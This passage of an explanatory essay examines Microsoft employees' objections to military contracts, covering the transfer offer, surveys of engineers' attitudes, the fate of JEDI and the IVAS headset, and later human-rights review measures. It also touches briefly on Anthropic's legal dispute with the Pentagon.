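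By 2026 that freedom looked less secure for companies already supplying the Pentagon. The Pentagon had responded to Anthropic's refusal by labelling the company a "supply chain risk", which threatened its business with other military contractors. In August a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the military has wide latitude to choose its suppliers but had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, according to a CNN report quoted in CDR Salamander's *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026). By October, however, a divided appeals court had allowed the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic's models from its supply chain. Anthropic argues that the decision exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Anthropic was trying to keep conditions on technology the military was already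 using, so its case is weak evidence of how the Pentagon would treat a company that, like Google in 2018, does not bid.

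## The points of disagreement and what later events show

Microsoft met none of the three demands in the HoloLens letter, but it offered employees who objected to military work the chance to look for another job in the company. How useful this was to an engineer depended on when they learned what their work was for.

### The transfer offer

In his October 2018 post for Microsoft, Smith told employees who wanted to change project or team, "for whatever reason", that "we support talent mobility". He added that the company often had open jobs and that its human resources staff would help people look. He encouraged them to apply but did not guarantee a move. An objector would still have needed a suitable vacancy and a manager willing to take them, and Smith did not say what would happen to someone who found neither. Still, employees did not have to give a reason, and Smith recognised that citizens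 of other countries might have their own reasons for avoiding some projects.

The offer worked well enough for an engineer whose manager proposed a job on IVAS in 2019, because the engineer knew what the headset was for and could say no before writing any code.

Suppose another engineer spent 2017 improving the way HoloLens tracks a user's hands, so that trainee surgeons could practise on a virtual patient. Teaching surgery was one of the uses that the HoloLens letter listed. The Army hired Microsoft in November 2018, and a few months later soldiers were trying out prototypes built on the HoloLens 2. Moving to the Xbox division then would not have taken the engineer's hand tracking out of the headset. If the engineer had stayed and worked only on the surgical product, any improvement to the shared software might have reached the Army too. The engineer could have avoided contributing only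 by leaving in 2017, when there was no Army contract to object to.

In the letter published by BuzzFeed News, the employees objected that Smith's suggestion of a transfer did nothing for workers who "are not properly informed of the use of their work". They were right that a transfer could not solve this problem. Earlier notice would have helped only a little, because the Army did not brief companies on the headset until August 2018, when much of the work on HoloLens was already done. No employer can foresee every use of a general-purpose product, but Microsoft could have told its engineers in advance which uses it would refuse.

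This kind of ignorance is common in the industry. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University surveyed AI professionals about Pentagon work in 2020. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), in *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*, report that only 17% of respondents always knew who was funding their projects. People who do not know who funds a project are poorly placed to ask to transfer off it.

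Microsoft did not say how many people moved, either in the post or in Smith's 2021 Senate testimony. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether many employees used the offer or whether managers honoured it.

### What employees thought

In that testimony, Smith also said that employees' support for the company's military policy let Microsoft recruit an "all-volunteer" and "all-star" team for a project like IVAS, from both inside and outside the company. If this was accurate, Microsoft deserves credit for not forcing anyone to join the Army project. But that does not help the engineers who had worked on HoloLens before the contract, since they had volunteered for something else.

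It is also weak evidence of what most employees thought. A company with more than 130,000 staff could probably find a few hundred enthusiasts for almost any well-funded project, even one that most of their colleagues disliked. For the same reason, the petition doesn't show that most employees opposed the work. Smith also had an interest in the matter, as the Army signed its much larger production agreement with Microsoft the following month.

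The CSET survey comes closest to a random poll of Microsoft's staff, although it covered the industry rather than Microsoft alone. Aiken and her colleagues used LinkedIn to randomly sample people with AI skills at companies in six American metropolitan areas, including Seattle. They emailed about 4,000 of them between March and May 2020 and received 160 replies, a response rate of 4%. Of those who answered the general question about working on Pentagon-funded AI projects, 38% were positive, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter were negative.

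The researchers also ran an experiment that bears directly on IVAS. They described one of five hypothetical Pentagon contracts to each respondent and asked how willing they would be to work on it. One was to use machine learning to make American soldiers more effective in battle "through the use of augmented reality headsets". 42% were willing to work on it, compared with 86% for a project to predict extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States.

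The 42% is a very rough estimate because it represents eight of only 19 people asked about that version. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 64%. The gap between the two kinds of work is more reliable, because it remained statistically significant when Aiken and colleagues pooled the American and international versions of each. Many people evidently accepted the Pentagon as a customer but objected to helping it fight.

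The respondents' likely reactions are more favourable to Microsoft. They most often said they would avoid working on a battlefield contract, which is what Smith's transfer offer was meant to allow. Few said they would resign or protest in public. The offer therefore suited the typical objector better than it suited the employees who wrote the letters. A petition will also miss many objectors, since most would rather quietly avoid the work or speak to a manager.

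The research organisation RAND ran a larger survey between December 2020 and April 2021, of 1,178 software engineers drawn from large technology companies, defence contractors and the alumni of leading universities. ExecutiveGov's *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley* reports that at least a third of respondents from three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. According to CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, 71% of RAND's respondents were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised. IVAS did not use force unsupervised, because a soldier still had to decide to fire.

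RAND's response rate was only 1.1%, and people with strong views may have been more likely to reply to either survey. Even so, the results make it hard to believe Smith's statement that Microsoft's employees "almost uniformly" did not object, unless they were very different from engineers elsewhere or the company's explanations were unusually persuasive. A sizeable minority probably disliked the idea of building a combat headset. Neither survey suggests that most engineers wanted their employers to stop working for the Pentagon.

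### What became of JEDI

The Pentagon awarded JEDI to Microsoft on 25 October 2019, exactly a year after Smith and Nadella had defended the bid at their staff meeting. Amazon sued the following month, arguing that the Pentagon had misjudged the bids and that President Donald Trump had used his power to deny it the contract. In February 2020 Judge Patricia Campbell-Smith halted Microsoft's work the day before the system was due to start. She found that Amazon would probably be able to show that the Pentagon had improperly evaluated Microsoft's offer.

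The Pentagon looked at the bids again and confirmed its choice of Microsoft in September 2020, but the dispute continued, and the Pentagon cancelled the JEDI contract on 6 July 2021. Its replacement, the Joint Warfighter Cloud Capability, went to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in December 2022, with a combined ceiling of $9 billion.

Rival companies and the courts caused this result, and the employees' ethical objections played no visible part. When Smith complained to the Senate in 2021 about "protests that undervalue the urgency of deploying the newest innovations", he meant legal challenges to contract awards. He asked Congress to put time limits on them.

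The employees did not get what they wanted from the cancellation either. Microsoft lost its chance to be the sole supplier but became one of four, so its engineers could still work on a military cloud without knowing what the military did with it. Google's return is perhaps more discouraging for them. In 2018 they had cited Google as the company that listened to its workers, and four years later it was selling cloud services to the Pentagon under JEDI's successor. Google had withdrawn from JEDI partly because of the single-supplier plan, which the Pentagon had since dropped, but its AI principles had evidently not kept it out permanently.

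### What became of IVAS

Microsoft's work for the Army grew. In March 2021, two years after employees wrote to ask Microsoft to cancel the HoloLens contract, the Army signed a production agreement with the company worth up to $21.88 billion over ten years. The Army planned to equip at least 120,000 soldiers.

Problems with the headset soon disrupted the plan. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Army bought 5,000 version 1.0 headsets in 2022 and 5,000 version 1.1 headsets in 2023, and these early versions reportedly gave users headaches, eyestrain and nausea. Soldiers also complained in 2022 that the headset was bulky, restricted their side vision and gave off a glow visible from hundreds of metres away. One said the devices "would have gotten us killed". Pentagon testers found that soldiers did better with the equipment they already had.

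Congress cut $230 million from the Army's request for the headset in December 2020, and in March 2022 withheld about $400 million more until the Army had completed its tests. The Pentagon's inspector general warned in 2022 that the Army had no proper measure of whether soldiers accepted the headset, and so risked wasting up to $21.88 billion on a device soldiers might not want to use.

Microsoft redesigned the display for version 1.2 so that soldiers could flip it up. The change narrowed the field of view from 70 degrees to 60, though the developers had been aiming for 80 in 2019. In October 2024 Microsoft discontinued the commercial HoloLens 2 but said it was still fully committed to IVAS. In February 2025, according to DOT&E, Microsoft asked the Army to let it transfer the contract to Anduril. The Army agreed in April 2025, cancelled a test of version 1.2 scheduled for that month, and stopped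 production.

In June 2026, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in *Weapon Systems Acquisition* that the programme cost an estimated $1.8 billion and that nearly 10,000 headsets will go into storage, apart from some that the Army may use for testing. The loss was far smaller than the inspector general had feared, because the Army never ordered most of what the 2021 agreement allowed, but after eight years the Army had no headset to give its soldiers.

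Officials have offered several explanations, all of them about the product or the way the Army bought it:

- An Army evaluation found that soldiers had difficulty wearing the headsets, which performed no better than existing equipment, according to a GAO report quoted in Army Times' *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals* (2026).
- The Army told Task & Purpose that the reliability of the first 10,000 was "not acceptable". Version 1.2 was better, but too expensive to produce in large numbers.
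- Carmen Malone, an assistant to the Pentagon's inspector general, blamed the Army's rushed and overly ambitious requirements, which pushed developers into using unproven technology. Militarnyi's *US Army Writes Off $1.8 Billion in IVAS Headsets Due to Defects* reports her testimony to the House of Representatives.

Employee protest does not appear among these reasons, and nausea, weight and poor performance in the dark are enough to explain the failure. Protest could have hurt the project indirectly by driving away good engineers, but there is no evidence that it did, and Smith's account of an all-star team of volunteers suggests it did not.

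The employees had written that the headset "will be deployed on the battlefield", but the Army never fielded it. Their moral objection was to being made to help build the headset, so it did not depend on whether the headset worked. But anyone who worried mainly about the people the headset might help to kill had less to fear than seemed likely in 2019.

The Army still wants such a device and has started a replacement programme, Soldier Borne Mission Command. It has awarded contracts worth $159 million to Anduril and $195 million to Rivet, a start-up. Sceptics had said from the beginning that someone else would do the work if Microsoft did not. Other companies have now taken it on, as the sceptics predicted, but only after Microsoft had spent more than six years on it.

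### Limits on customers and a say for staff

Microsoft rejected the letter's call to end weapons work when it signed the 2021 production agreement. On 25 September 2025, it enforced a narrower limit against a different military customer by restricting services to the Israeli unit that the Guardian had linked to mass surveillance of Palestinians.

In August 2025, amid ongoing protests at the company's headquarters in Redmond, employees, former employees and local activists set up a camp there, and some protesters held a sit-in at Smith's office (KIRO 7, *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties*, 2026).

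Hossam Nasr, a former Microsoft engineer who helps to organise the campaign No Azure for Apartheid (Azure is Microsoft's cloud service), told KIRO 7 that the restriction was "validation that direct action works". Microsoft acted a month after the sit-in, which fits his claim, but the Guardian's evidence was probably more important. The surveillance it reported would break a rule Microsoft already had. *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up*, published by Microsoft, says that under its terms of service the company does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. The protests may have made Microsoft act sooner or more firmly, but their effect cannot be separated from that of the reporting.

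The HoloLens letter had no such rule to cite. The Israeli case therefore supports the employees' second demand, for a public acceptable use policy, because journalists and staff could hold the company to a written limit.

The same case shows how hard such a policy is to enforce. A shareholder proposal published by IPJC (2026), a social-justice centre in Seattle, points out that the Guardian, not Microsoft's own human rights checks, found the misuse. The newspaper had information that Microsoft "could not access". Microsoft says that, out of respect for customers' privacy, neither it nor its outside reviewers looked at the Israeli ministry's content during the investigation. In 2018 the employees had asked how workers on JEDI would know whether they were aiding surveillance, and in this case, seven years later, the company itself had not known. A ban on weapons would be similarly hard to enforce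 on a cloud contract but would have been easy to apply to IVAS, where Microsoft's engineers built the targeting display themselves.

Investors had started asking about this before the restriction. *Microsoft Has a Due Diligence Problem*, a shareholder campaign document, says that 59 shareholders with more than $80 million in Microsoft stock filed a proposal in July 2025 asking the company to publish an assessment of how well its checks detected misuse by customers such as armies. The employees had wanted something similar from an outside board, although a published report could not have enforced anything.

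In June 2026 Microsoft finished a second review, for which it had hired the law firm Covington & Burling. It said its "factual findings remain the same" (quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*) and announced changes to its procedures. The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) lists among them a stronger review of national security work before the company signs a contract. Microsoft will also periodically check whether customers follow its acceptable use policies, for instance when political circumstances change, according to Arab News' *Microsoft to tighten human rights controls following inquiry*.

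A review before signing is the change that would have mattered most in 2018, when Microsoft was competing for the Army's headset contract, but it is still an internal review. Although Covington was an outside firm and Microsoft published a summary of its work, the company chose the firm and decided what to do about its recommendations. The employees had asked for a standing board with the power to enforce a policy.

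Microsoft now conducts more internal AI reviews than it used to. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts more than 450 reviews of "Sensitive Uses" between July 2025 and June 2026. This figure measures the reviewers' workload. To judge how strict they were, an employee would also need to know how many projects they refused or changed, and whether any of those were military.

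Staff also gained new channels for reporting concerns internally, according to Edelson (2026), in ynet's Hebrew-language *After the storm over the IDF and 8200*. These partly address employees' complaints that they had not been kept informed. Someone who learns of a troubling use can now raise it without organising a petition. But an employee has to know about a use before reporting it, and managers still make the decision. The channels therefore fall short of the "say in how our work is used" that the HoloLens protesters had demanded.

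The protests continued after these changes. In July 2026 a Microsoft technician in Italy resigned over the company's support for the Israeli military. The technician urged colleagues to act, telling them that they built the company's technology and had "the power and the responsibility" (translation from ynet's *Join the workers' intifada*, 2026). In August, a year after the camp at Redmond, the organisers were still calling on Microsoft to cut all ties with the Israeli military.
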